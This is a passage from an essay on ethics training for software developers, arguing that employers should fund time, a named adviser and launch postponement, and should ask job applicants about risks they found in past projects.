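But those teams had found their problems. The medical developer who didn't know what the problems were could not have asked for time to fix them. Developers therefore still need training, but employers should also provide paid hours for the work, a named person to consult and a way to postpone a launch. Managers should take the course too, because they will decide whether developers can use what they learn.

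Employers also influence what students learn before they are hired. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites research suggesting that when the most sought-after jobs reward only technical skill, students conclude that they don't need to think about ethics. A company could begin to change this with little effort by asking applicants about a risk they found in an earlier project and what they did about it.
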